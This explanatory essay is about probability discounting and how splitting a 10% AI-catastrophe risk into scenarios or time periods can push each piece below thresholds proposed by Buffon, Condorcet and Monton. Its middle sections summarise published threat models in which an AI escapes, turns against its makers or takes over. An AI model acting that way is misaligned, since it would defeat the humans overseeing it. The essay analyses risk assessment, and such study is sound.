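# Ignoring small probabilities of AI catastrophe: how the verdict depends on the way the risk is divided

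## What does it mean to ignore small probabilities?

Probability discounting is the view that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero when deciding what to do. The idea dates from the early eighteenth century and belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Philosophers have recently returned to it because the standard theory of rational choice seems to imply that very improbable events can determine what a person should do. A problem with the view is that how small a probability is depends partly on how one divides up the possibilities. A large risk, such as a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence within a century, is also the sum of many small risks, and someone who ignores each small one may end up ignoring the whole risk.

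### Expected utility

The introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a donor choosing between two charities. Charity A will certainly save one life. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and will otherwise save nobody. Decision theorists treat each option as a prospect, which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Charity B's possible outcomes are 1,000 lives saved (probability 0.01) and no lives saved (probability 0.99).

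A state, by contrast, is a way the world may be that determines what each available act would lead to. Suppose Charity B builds a flood barrier for a village of 1,000 people, and there is a 1% chance of a flood that would drown them all without it. The two states, neither of which the donor controls, are "the flood comes" and "no flood comes". If the flood comes, a gift to Charity B saves 1,000 people and a gift to Charity A saves one. If it doesn't, a gift to Charity B saves nobody and a gift to Charity A still saves one.

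Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. To find the expected utility of a prospect X, one multiplies the utility u of each outcome o by its probability p and adds up the results:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

If each life saved counts as one unit of utility, Charity A has an expected utility of 1 × 1 = 1 and Charity B has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. Under orthodox decision theory, the donor should choose the option with the higher expected utility, which is Charity B, although the money will very probably do no good.

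*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) reviews two arguments for maximising expected utility. The first is that, over many similar choices, the average result is very likely to be close to the expected utility. The second is a theorem showing that anyone whose preferences meet four consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Kosonen points out that the first argument fails when a bet's prize is improbable enough. If even a lifetime of such bets will almost certainly never win the prize, then taking them will almost certainly turn out worse than declining them.

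### Pascal's mugging

The standard illustration is *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue by Bostrom (2009) named after a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger says that he has magical powers and will repay Pascal in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has such powers, and will use them to keep any promise he makes, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days, minus the one he gives up.

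The mugger's success depends on Pascal's utility being unbounded. For Pascal, 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and so on without limit. However low a probability he gives the mugger of keeping a promise, some finite promise is large enough to outweigh it, provided the probability does not shrink as the promise grows. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal sensibly gives the mugger perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning 100 livres and a much lower chance of returning 20,000. The mugger gets around this by asking for a single probability that covers every promise, which a more careful Pascal would have refused to give.

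Distrusting strangers does not solve the problem. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives another case, in which the devil visits someone with a year left to live and offers a trade that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by a tenth of a percent, so each one raises expected utility. After some 50,000 trades, the person has a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die at once. Philosophers call the view that justifies such trades fanaticism. It holds that, however large a sure good is and however small a chance is, some prize is great enough to make the chance of it worth more than the sure good. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues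 from such cases that people should not maximise expected utility, because those who do will, with high probability, needlessly end up "poor and on death's door".

### Bernoulli's proposal

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had met the same difficulty in a game of chance now called the St. Petersburg game. In its simplest form, one player tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the other 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. The chance halves with every toss while the prize doubles, so each possible length of game adds half a coin to the expected payment, and the total is infinite. Yet Bernoulli observed that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

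He proposed his remedy in a February 1714 letter to Pierre Rémond de Montmort about an earlier version of the game, played with a die. In Richard Pulskamp's translation, *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), he writes that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even though they can contribute a very great expectation. Some philosophers call the view Nicolausian discounting after him.

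Bernoulli never turned the remark into an exact rule. Kosonen states the simplest one, under the name naive discounting. Fix a threshold t. For each prospect, drop every outcome whose own probability is below t, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they again sum to one, and choose the prospect with the highest expected utility on the rescaled figures. In symbols:

EUₜ(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o) ÷ Σ p(o), where both sums run over only the outcomes with p(o) ≥ t

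An outcome with a probability of exactly t is therefore kept. Dividing by the total probability of the remaining outcomes rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. One of Kosonen's prospects gives $10 with probability 0.5, $100 with probability 0.01 and nothing with probability 0.49. If utility equals dollars, its expected utility is 5 + 1 = 6. With a threshold of 0.03 (far too high to be plausible, but easy to work with), a naive discounter drops the $100 outcome, is left with a total probability of 0.99, and values the prospect at 5 ÷ 0.99, or about 5.05. The same procedure has a larger effect in Pascal's case. Once he drops the one outcome in which the mugger pays up, only the certain loss of his wallet remains, so he refuses the offer.

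Under state discounting, one instead ignores every state whose probability is below t and maximises expected utility over the rest. The results can differ from those of naive discounting, because an outcome can have a probability of at least t even if every state that leads to it falls below t. Kosonen also examines more elaborate versions, including tail discounting, which ignores only the very best and very worst extremes of a prospect.

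### How small is small enough?

In a 1728 letter to the mathematician Gabriel Cramer, Bernoulli doubted that there is a precise limit below which probabilities can be ignored. He wrote that there is no more reason to treat a probability of 1/100 as zero than one of 1/99. Others have proposed specific thresholds.

The French naturalist Buffon based his threshold on a danger that sensible people disregard, the danger of dying today. In his essay of 1777, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated as *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, he reports from mortality tables that the odds are 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 will survive the next 24 hours. Healthy men of that age do not fear dying before tomorrow, so Buffon concluded that a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less should count as zero. This rule ignores a probability exactly at the threshold, whereas Kosonen's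 definition keeps it. By Buffon's rule, a man with one ticket in a lottery of one prize and ten thousand blanks should have no hope of winning. If he hopes anyway and buys a ticket every day, Buffon suggests betting him at even odds that he will die before he wins.

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, accepted the method but not the number. Mortality tables include people who are already ill and not free of fear, so Bernoulli thought the reasoning led to something nearer 1 in 100,000. Buffon granted the point about the tables but kept his threshold. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises the deeper objection that the fact that men of 56 ignore a risk does not show that they ought to, unless everyday reactions to risk are always rational.

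The mathematician and political thinker Condorcet also worked from daily risks of death, but he used the difference between two of them. Kosonen gives Condorcet's threshold as 1 in 144,768, the amount by which a 47-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day exceeds a 37-year-old's. One minus that fraction is about 0.999993. Daston's *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* (2007) begins with this figure, which Condorcet calculated in 1785 to express the acceptable risk of a false conviction in a just society.

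Monton's threshold is far lower, about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Monton thinks a rational person may neglect the chance that a fair coin will land tails at least fifty times in a row, so Kosonen places the threshold between 1/2⁵⁰ and 1/2⁵¹.

Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion falls below all three thresholds, so under any of them he would keep his wallet. But Buffon's threshold is some 200 billion times Monton's. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore a one-in-a-million danger, while Monton would give it full weight. This spread doesn't trouble Monton, who holds that each person may set their own threshold. Kosonen finds that reasonable for an individual's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospects really are better.

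Philosophers also disagree about whether ignoring small probabilities is required or only permitted. Monton argues that people ought to discount very small probabilities to zero, while Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues only that they may. On Smith's account, decision theory already tells people to ignore outcomes of probability zero, and no norm for actual decisions can demand infinite precision, so anyone who ignores outcomes close enough to zero has done all that rationality requires. The threshold can vary with the decision and the person, and Smith allows that it might not apply at all to prospects with only finitely many possible outcomes. A drawback of this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry brings out, is that it doesn't prohibit someone from taking the small probabilities into account and paying a fortune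 to play the St. Petersburg game.

### Dividing the possibilities

All of these thresholds apply to the probability of an event. So far the flood has been a single event, but it can be divided into several. A partition is a division of all the possibilities into pieces that do not overlap and leave nothing out. "Flood" and "no flood" form a partition. If the water could come from the river or the sea, but never from both, then "river flood", "sea flood" and "no flood" form another. The three-piece partition is a refinement of the two-piece one, which means that every new piece lies wholly inside an old one. The refinement describes the village's situation in more detail without changing it.

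The extra detail makes no difference to expected utility. Let each kind of flood have a probability of 0.5%. Charity B's barrier is then worth 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 10, as before. In general, if one splits an outcome of utility u into two pieces with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

p₁ · u + p₂ · u = (p₁ + p₂) · u

and since one can repeat the step, the same holds for any finite number of pieces. It holds even where the finer description brings out a difference in value (a sea flood might threaten fewer people, say), as long as the utility of the undivided outcome was the probability-weighted average of its parts. A rule that gives the same verdict however one divides the possibilities is partition-invariant, and maximising expected utility is such a rule.

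A threshold has no such property, because p₁ and p₂ can each be below t while their sum is above it. If t is 0.8%, a naive discounter who treats the barrier's success as one outcome, with a probability of 1%, keeps it, values Charity B at roughly 10 and gives to Charity B. If the same donor counts "a thousand saved from the river" and "a thousand saved from the sea" as separate outcomes, both fall below the threshold. The donor then drops them, rescales the remaining 99% to 100%, values Charity B at zero and gives to Charity A. The split is even more natural for a state discounter, since a river flood and a sea flood are different states even if the villagers' fate is the same in both. Describing a possibility more finely can push it below the threshold but cannot lift it above, because a part is never more probable than the whole.

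Bernoulli came close to this in the 1728 letter. He assumed that a man who will not pay 20 coins for the coin game must regard any larger prize as impossible, and he asked how small a probability the man was treating as null. The chances of all the prizes of 32 coins and above add up to 1/32. If the man treats a probability of 1/32 as null, he must also ignore the prize of 16 coins, which has exactly that probability, and the game is worth 2 coins. But Bernoulli wrote that perhaps one should take the large prizes singly. Each of them has a probability below 1/32, so the prize of 16 coins still counts, and the game is worth 2½ coins, the value he gave in a 1732 letter to his cousin Daniel. He was not sure which way of reasoning was right.

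A discrepancy of half a coin is modest, but naive discounting doesn't limit how large the discrepancy can get. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, so each order has a probability far below even Monton's threshold, yet every shuffle produces one of them. If outcomes are described in enough detail, all of them have negligible probabilities, which Kosonen calls the outcome individuation problem. A naive discounter who treats each order of the pack as a separate outcome therefore ignores every possible outcome, and the formula for EUₜ becomes zero divided by zero.

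## How can a likely catastrophe be divided into scenarios that are each ignored?

The failure is easy to notice with the pack of cards. It is harder to notice when someone describes only the bad outcomes in detail, because the formula then gives a definite answer that ignores those outcomes.

### How many pieces it takes

Suppose that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within a century (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, not a forecast), and that a government ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 10,000. The government can buy a safety programme that would halve the risk. A catastrophe would lower utility by 1,000 units, and buying the programme would lower it by 1. If the government treats the catastrophe as a single outcome, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−1,000) = −100, while the programme has an expected utility of 0.05 × (−1,000) − 1 = −51, so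 the government buys the programme.

Now suppose its advisers divide the catastrophe into 1,001 equally probable scenarios, no two of which can both happen. Each scenario has a probability of 0.1 ÷ 1,001, which is just under 1 in 10,000, and the programme would halve that. The government ignores all 1,001 scenarios and rescales the chance of no catastrophe to 100%. Doing nothing is now worth 0 and the programme is worth −1, so the government rejects the programme even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

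In general, dividing a risk P into n equal pieces gives each piece a probability of P/n. That is below the threshold t whenever

n > P/t

so the whole risk disappears once the number of pieces exceeds P/t. For a 10% risk, the three historical thresholds require very different numbers of pieces:

| Threshold | P/t | Equal pieces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 14,476.8 | 14,477 |
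| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | about 200 trillion | over 200 trillion |

The first row uses Kosonen's definition of the threshold. Under Buffon's own, 1,000 pieces would be enough.

The formula also implies that if 1,000 or fewer exclusive scenarios cover the whole 10%, at least one has a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more, so the discounter keeps it. If the scenarios are unequal, the discounter may ignore only part of the risk. For example, if one scenario has a probability of 4% and the other 6% is spread evenly over 1,000 scenarios, the discounter drops the 6%, keeps the 4%, and rescales it to about 4.3%. The government in the example would still buy its programme, but would value it at less than half of what it is worth.

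Dividing the good outcomes has the opposite effect. Suppose the advisers leave the catastrophe whole and divide the 90% chance of a safe century into 9,001 equally likely versions that differ in, say, who wins which elections. Each version has a probability below 1 in 10,000, so the discounter ignores it. The catastrophe is the only outcome left, and after rescaling the discounter treats it as certain. Division therefore makes people ignore whichever outcomes they have described in the most detail, good or bad. In writing on AI risk, those tend to be the catastrophes.

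### Scenarios that can happen together

The 1,001 scenarios were exclusive, which is why their probabilities add up to the total. Real scenarios often lack this property. An engineered epidemic and an attack on power grids could both happen in the same century. If n such scenarios each have a probability p, and none makes any other more or less likely, then each has a probability of 1 − p of not happening. The probability that none of them happens is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one is

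1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is a little less than n × p, because the simple sum counts a century with two disasters twice. One thousand independent scenarios at 1 in 10,000 each give a total of about 9.5%, compared with 10% for mutually exclusive ones. Dividing a 10% risk so that each scenario falls below Buffon's threshold therefore takes 1,054 independent scenarios instead of 1,001 exclusive ones.

Scenarios can also overlap because they describe partly the same events. For two of them,

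P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

When scenarios overlap, the sum of their probabilities is only an upper limit on the chance that at least one of them happens. If two scenarios each have a probability of 6% and there is a 2% chance of both, the chance of at least one is 10%, not 12%. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) lists four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans and points out that they are compatible. For example, an AI that had slowly acquired a great deal of power might also find a way to make itself far more capable, and its takeover would then fit two of the descriptions.

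How much risk a discounter ignores depends greatly on how much the scenarios overlap. Suppose a list has 10,000 scenarios, each with a probability just under 1 in 10,000. If they are mutually exclusive, it is almost certain that one of them will happen. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%. If all 10,000 describe the same event in different words, the chance is still just under 1 in 10,000, which is the kind of risk the discounter intends to ignore. A naive discounter who considers the scenarios one at a time ignores every one of them in all three cases.

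A long list of ways AI could destroy civilisation therefore doesn't prove that the danger is large. The objection to ignoring each scenario requires an independent estimate of the total probability, or at least a reason to think that the scenarios don't overlap much.

A list can also miss catastrophes that several of its entries cause together. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an overt takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which lesser harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. None of these harms has to be catastrophic by itself. If a list contains only events that would be catastrophic on their own, the sum of their probabilities is an upper limit on the chance that at least one of them happens, but not on the chance of such a collapse.

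### How finely people divide AI catastrophe

Writers on AI risk have good reasons for listing scenarios. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala complains that most discussion follows a single story, in which a research group builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He agrees with critics that such a specific story contains many burdensome details, each of which makes it less probable. If a story requires five events, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, its probability is about 3%. Sotala answers that catastrophe doesn't depend on that one story, because "A or B or C" might happen and any of them could be enough.

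He sets out the options in a table. An AI might gain a decisive advantage, enough for world domination, or a "major" one, enough to cause ten million or more deaths. It might turn against its makers only when it is very capable, or earlier, to act before a rival AI does. It might acquire dangerous abilities through an intelligence explosion, through skill at biological or cyber warfare alone, or as companies and governments gradually hand over their functions. It might escape, or its owners might release it for profit, out of desperation, or because they trust it. There might be one such AI or many.

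Sotala combines these options into four sample scenarios, but the table allows many more. It has two levels of advantage, nine sources of capability, nine ways to achieve autonomy and two possible numbers of AIs. Distinguishing between a high and a low level of capability at which an AI would stop cooperating gives 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 648 combinations. A 10% risk spread evenly over them would give each a probability of about 1.5 in 10,000, slightly above Buffon's threshold. One more two-way distinction, such as whether the AI comes from a company or a government, would double the number to 1,296 and put every combination below that threshold. Five such distinctions in total would put every combination below Condorcet's threshold, and thirty-nine would put every combination below Monton's.

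The calculation is artificial, since some of the combinations make little sense, some overlap, and they are certainly not equally likely. But it shows that even a low threshold does little to stop a likely catastrophe from being divided into scenarios that are each ignored. Each yes-or-no question about the future doubles the number of scenarios, so a few dozen questions are enough to lower their average probability from Buffon's threshold to Monton's.

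Published lists of AI risks already have more than 1,001 entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks, taken from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that a single update added about 200 risk categories. But dividing 10% by 1,700 would be a mistake, because many of the entries, such as unequal performance across groups of users, are not catastrophes, and with an average of about 70 entries per subdomain, some are bound to overlap. The database was built to help people find and manage risks, and its entries don't have to be mutually exclusive.

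A state discounter has to treat each of these causal routes as a separate state, like the river flood and the sea flood. A naive discounter can avoid this by counting "everyone dies" as one outcome however it comes about, since its probability is then the sum over all the routes, which is still 10%. But naive discounting has no rule against including the route in the description of the outcome, and doing so divides the 10% among separate outcomes again.

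*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) divides survival, rather than catastrophe, into scenarios. Humanity might survive because scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, because people ban the research, because powerful AIs have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity, or because people can reliably detect and disable the ones with dangerous goals. Destruction requires all four safeguards to fail. Its probability is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each safeguard a 10% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

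The most optimistic of their calculations gives each safeguard a 90% chance. The probability of destruction is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, which happens to be exactly Buffon's threshold. Buffon would have ignored it and Kosonen's discounter would keep it. Cappelen and colleagues consider such optimism unreasonable given the difficulties they raise for each safeguard, and they put the risk at 5% or more. (They have a period of a few thousand years in mind, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their figures are not estimates of the 10% in the example.)

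Their method treats the catastrophe as a single outcome. They expressly decline to compare the likelihood of destruction by military weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment. All their totals except the most optimistic are hundreds of times larger than Buffon's threshold, so a discounter who accepts one of these larger totals has to take the risk into account. If the same discounter divided the 6.25% into 626 equally likely ways of being destroyed, each would fall just below the threshold, and the discounter would ignore them all.

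It is much less clear whether any critic of AI risk has actually reasoned this way. Cappelen and colleagues remark that the natural reaction to a story of destruction is to call it speculative, and Sotala mentions people who object to over-specific stories, but neither names a critic who goes through the scenarios and dismisses each as too improbable. The online list *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* collects objections of a different kind, each meant to refute worries about superintelligence as a whole. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warn that attention to human extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with the harm AI does today. Their argument is about priorities and doesn't require ignoring risks below some probability threshold. It would be unfair to accuse such critics of ignoring a large risk piece by piece.

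The people who most often assess scenarios one at a time are those who take the risks seriously. In a survey of how people might misuse advanced AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk rates each scenario separately on how likely it is and how likely it would be to end in existential catastrophe. This is a fine way to organise research, but a reader who ignores probabilities below a threshold would be making a mistake if they compared each rating with that threshold and never looked at the total.

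### When the outcomes really differ

The advisers have only redescribed one catastrophe, and a sensible discounter might refuse to let a choice of words affect the decision. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes a case in which the division comes from the facts.

Boris and Doris are military commanders in opposing armies. Each has an absolute duty not to kill civilians, which Barrington models by giving such killings infinite negative value. Both want to test the same new missile. A successful test is worth 10 units, and not testing is worth 0. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting an occupied building, and both commanders ignore states with a probability below 0.3%. The cases differ only in what a faulty missile would hit. Boris's would hit a building with 100 people in it, while Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 people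 or one with 101.

| Commander | Missile works | Missile malfunctions | States ignored | Value of firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boris | 0.996 | 0.004 (100 die) | none | −∞ |
| Doris | 0.996 | 0.002 (99 die), 0.002 (101 die) | both malfunctions | 10 |

Boris is not permitted to fire, because his 0.004 probability of killing civilians is above the threshold of 0.003. Doris's risk is split between two states with a probability of 0.002 each, so she ignores both and is permitted to fire. Yet the two missiles are equally likely to kill civilians, and the expected number of deaths is the same.

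The example also works with a finite value. If each death counts as a loss of 1,000 units, ordinary expected utility gives firing a value of about −390 for both commanders, so neither should fire. State discounting still lets Doris fire, because it ignores each state in which someone dies.

Barrington notes that this is not strictly a partition problem, because a partition problem involves two descriptions of one world, and Boris and Doris are in different worlds. He thinks that makes it worse. A discounter facing a partition problem can hope to solve it by finding the one correct description. Here Boris and Doris each already have the description that suits their own situation, and the results still conflict.

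A discounter can ignore a risk of any size if it is divided among enough possible targets, because the probability of hitting each one then falls below the threshold. By the P/t formula, a missile with a 90% chance of hitting an occupied building would need 301 equally likely targets, all with different numbers of people inside. Each target then has a probability of just under 0.3%, so the commander ignores all of them, rescales the 10% chance of a successful test to certainty, and fires.

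Doris needs a reason to lump the two buildings together as one outcome. One might argue that a difference of two deaths can hardly decide whether she may fire, and this is tempting for someone with an absolute duty not to kill, because both malfunctions break that duty. But her reason can't be that the two outcomes are equally bad in every respect, since two more people die in one of them.

AI catastrophes differ from each other far more than Doris's two buildings do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints that includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Sotala defines a catastrophe as starting at ten million deaths. There are nearly eight billion possible death tolls between that number and the whole human population of about eight billion, and each is a slightly different outcome. If a 10% risk were spread evenly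 over them, each would have a probability of about 1 in 80 billion. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore every one, although Monton would still take them all into account.

The even spread is unrealistic in that much of the probability might be concentrated on extinction, which is a single death toll because everyone dies. A discounter who distinguishes outcomes only by the number of deaths could therefore ignore a large risk of killing billions of people but not everyone, and still give full weight to a smaller risk of extinction. That priority may seem sensible, but the discounter would hold it for the wrong reason, namely that extinction is a single number rather than that it is worse.

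### How dividing a risk changes people's estimates

All of these calculations hold the total at 10%, however many pieces it is divided into. The way an event is divided doesn't change its probability, but psychologists have found that it often affects how probable people think the event is. This effect is separate from any effect of a threshold.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. A person compares how much support, or evidence, comes to mind for a hypothesis H and for its alternative A:

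judged probability of H = s(H) ÷ [s(H) + s(A)]

Listing the specific possibilities within H, which psychologists call "unpacking" H, usually increases its support. Suppose someone gives "an AI catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9, and so judges a catastrophe to be 10% likely. If a list of specific catastrophes raises the support for "an AI catastrophe" to 2, the judged probability becomes 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%. Unpacking "no AI catastrophe" usually lowers the judged probability of a catastrophe.

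Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, whose work involves estimating probabilities. The doctors read a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them, chosen at random, estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw a longer list, which added appendicitis and two other diagnoses before "none of the above". "None of the above" on the short list covers the same possibilities as the three added diagnoses plus "none of the above" on the long one. The doctors with the short list gave it an average of 50%, but those with the long list gave the four options a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was correspondingly lower with the long list, at 16% instead of 31%.

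Those doctors may have forgotten about appendicitis until the list reminded them, but a second experiment suggests that forgetting is probably not the full explanation. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes. The average was 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these must happen, yet the averages add up to 164%. Physicians would not forget that a patient might live for five years, so the paper attributes the excess to attention, which made the named outcome seem more likely than the unnamed ones.

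People might also overestimate whatever someone asks them about. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this by giving the same case to 149 medical students. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and half estimated the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so the excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities and both were named. In another experiment, listing diagnoses also affected decisions. Among 148 students reading about a woman with fever and headache, 32% recommended a brain scan when the text named several possible diagnoses, compared with 20% when it named only sinusitis.

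Unpacking and discounting thus have opposite effects on someone reading a list of AI scenarios. Unpacking tends to raise the judged total, because the reader gives each scenario some attention of its own. Discounting applies a threshold to each scenario separately, and the average probability per scenario falls as the list grows, as long as the judged total grows more slowly than the number of scenarios. Suppose that listing the scenarios inflated a 10% risk to 16.4%, the same proportion as in Tel Aviv. Someone who added up the probabilities would be more worried than before. Someone who discounted using Buffon's threshold would still ignore the whole risk if it were divided into 1,641 equally likely scenarios instead of 1,001.

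However much people inflate their estimates, the average probability on a list of more than 10,000 scenarios can reach 1 in 10,000 only if the total exceeds 100%. Estimates could still add up to that much if people avoid very small numbers. A person who never writes down anything below 1 in 1,000 would give 1,001 exclusive scenarios a total of at least 100.1%, and a discounter using those figures would ignore none of them.

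The number of events listed also biases people's estimates. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), found that estimates lean towards equal shares for all the events listed. Their explanation is that people start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. For example, someone who considers whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week has two possibilities and may start from 1/2, while someone who considers which day will be the hottest has seven and may start from 1/7.

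The weather question comes from experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reviews a replication in which Ding and Feldman repeated four of the original studies with 603 US participants. Eight effects went in the same direction as in the original, but seven of those were smaller, and another two were indistinguishable from zero. The bias seems to be real but weaker than it first appeared.

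Even a modest bias of this kind could matter for forecasts about AI. Suppose a person's evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, but their estimate gives a weight of 20% to the equal-shares starting point. If the question is only whether there will be a catastrophe, the starting point is 50% and the estimate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. If the list has nine kinds of catastrophe and one entry for "no catastrophe", the starting point is 90% and the estimate is 26%. If it has one entry for catastrophe and nine kinds of safe future, the starting point and the estimate are both 10%. The 20% weight is invented, and the experiments with doctors and weather questions may not carry over to forecasts about AI, but the example shows why one should ask which list a forecaster had in mind before comparing the estimate with a threshold.

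The same caution applies to dividing survival. In the moderate calculation of Cappelen and colleagues, each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the same figure a person with no information might give for any yes-or-no question. The result then depends heavily on the number of safeguards. A fifth safeguard at 50% would lower the probability of destruction from 6.25% to about 3.1%. Fourteen in total would lower it to 1 in 16,384, which is small enough that a discounter with Buffon's threshold could ignore the catastrophe without dividing it.

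## Does it matter whether risk is counted by the century, the year or the day?

People can also divide a risk by date, without inventing any scenarios. Kosonen imagines human extinction from an asteroid impact on 4 January 2055 between 13:00 and 14:00, then from an impact between 14:00 and 15:00, and so on. Kosonen repeats the example with a pandemic in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. Kosonen says it "would be mad" to ignore a high total risk because each hour's share is tiny, but it is difficult to see how naive discounting can avoid doing so.

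The same thing happens with AI. A century has 876,600 hours, so if the 10% risk is spread evenly over them, the chance of a catastrophe in any given hour is less than 1 in 8 million. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore the risk in every hour, and so ignore the risk over the whole century.

### From a century to a second

To find out when each threshold fails, assume a constant hazard: as long as no catastrophe has happened yet, the chance of one in the next year (or month, or day) is always the same. Let h be the chance for one period and n the number of periods in a century. As with independent scenarios, the chances of getting through each period safely multiply, so

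(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.9, which gives h = 1 − 0.9^(1/n)

If the century is divided into years, n is 100 and h is about 1 in 950. That is slightly more than a hundredth of 10%, because a catastrophe can happen in a later year only if none has happened before. Seen from today, the chance that it happens in the hundredth year is about 1 in 1,054, and the chances for all hundred years add up to exactly 10%.

| Period | Chance of catastrophe | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
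|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 10% | kept | kept | kept |
| Year | about 1 in 950 | kept | kept | kept |
| Month | 8.8 in 100,000 | ignored | kept | kept |
| Week | 2 in 100,000 | ignored | kept | kept |
| Day | 2.9 in a million | ignored | ignored | kept |
| Second | 3.3 in 100 billion | ignored | ignored | kept |

A discounter with Buffon's threshold ignores the risk once it is divided into periods shorter than about 35 days. With Condorcet's threshold, the periods must be shorter than about two and a half days, and with Monton's, about 15 millionths of a second. Nobody dates catastrophes that precisely, so a very low threshold makes the problem remote, but it doesn't remove it, because a risk can be divided by date and scenario together. Specifying the hour divides a risk almost as finely as twenty yes-or-no questions would. Someone who divided each of Sotala's 648 combinations by hour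 would need only nineteen further yes-or-no distinctions, instead of thirty-nine, to put every part of the risk below Monton's threshold.

A real risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over the century. Suppose half of the 10% falls in the first ten years and the other half in the following ninety. The chance is about 4 in 10,000 for each month of the first decade and about 5 in 100,000 for each later month. Someone who applies Buffon's threshold month by month takes the first half of the risk seriously and ignores the second, although the two are equally large.

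If the chance of catastrophe is just under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 every year, the total for the century is about 1%, and a discounter who counts by the year ignores all of it. A discounter who counts by the month can ignore a total of about 11%, and one who counts by the day can ignore about 97%. Kosonen quotes a deliberately conservative estimate of at least 1 in 1,000 for an AI-driven catastrophe in the next hundred years that is as bad as extinction or worse. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the yearly chance is about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of Buffon's threshold, so even a discounter who counts by the year would ignore it.

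### A threshold needs a period

Buffon's 1 in 10,000 was originally a daily risk of death. A man who ran that risk every day for a year would have a 3.6% chance of dying. Even if he didn't worry about dying before tomorrow, he might sensibly make a will because of the risk of dying this year.

Condorcet's threshold is also daily and comes to about 0.25% over a year and 22% over a century. Monton's threshold isn't tied to a period of time, and someone who tosses a coin for long enough will probably see fifty tails in a row.

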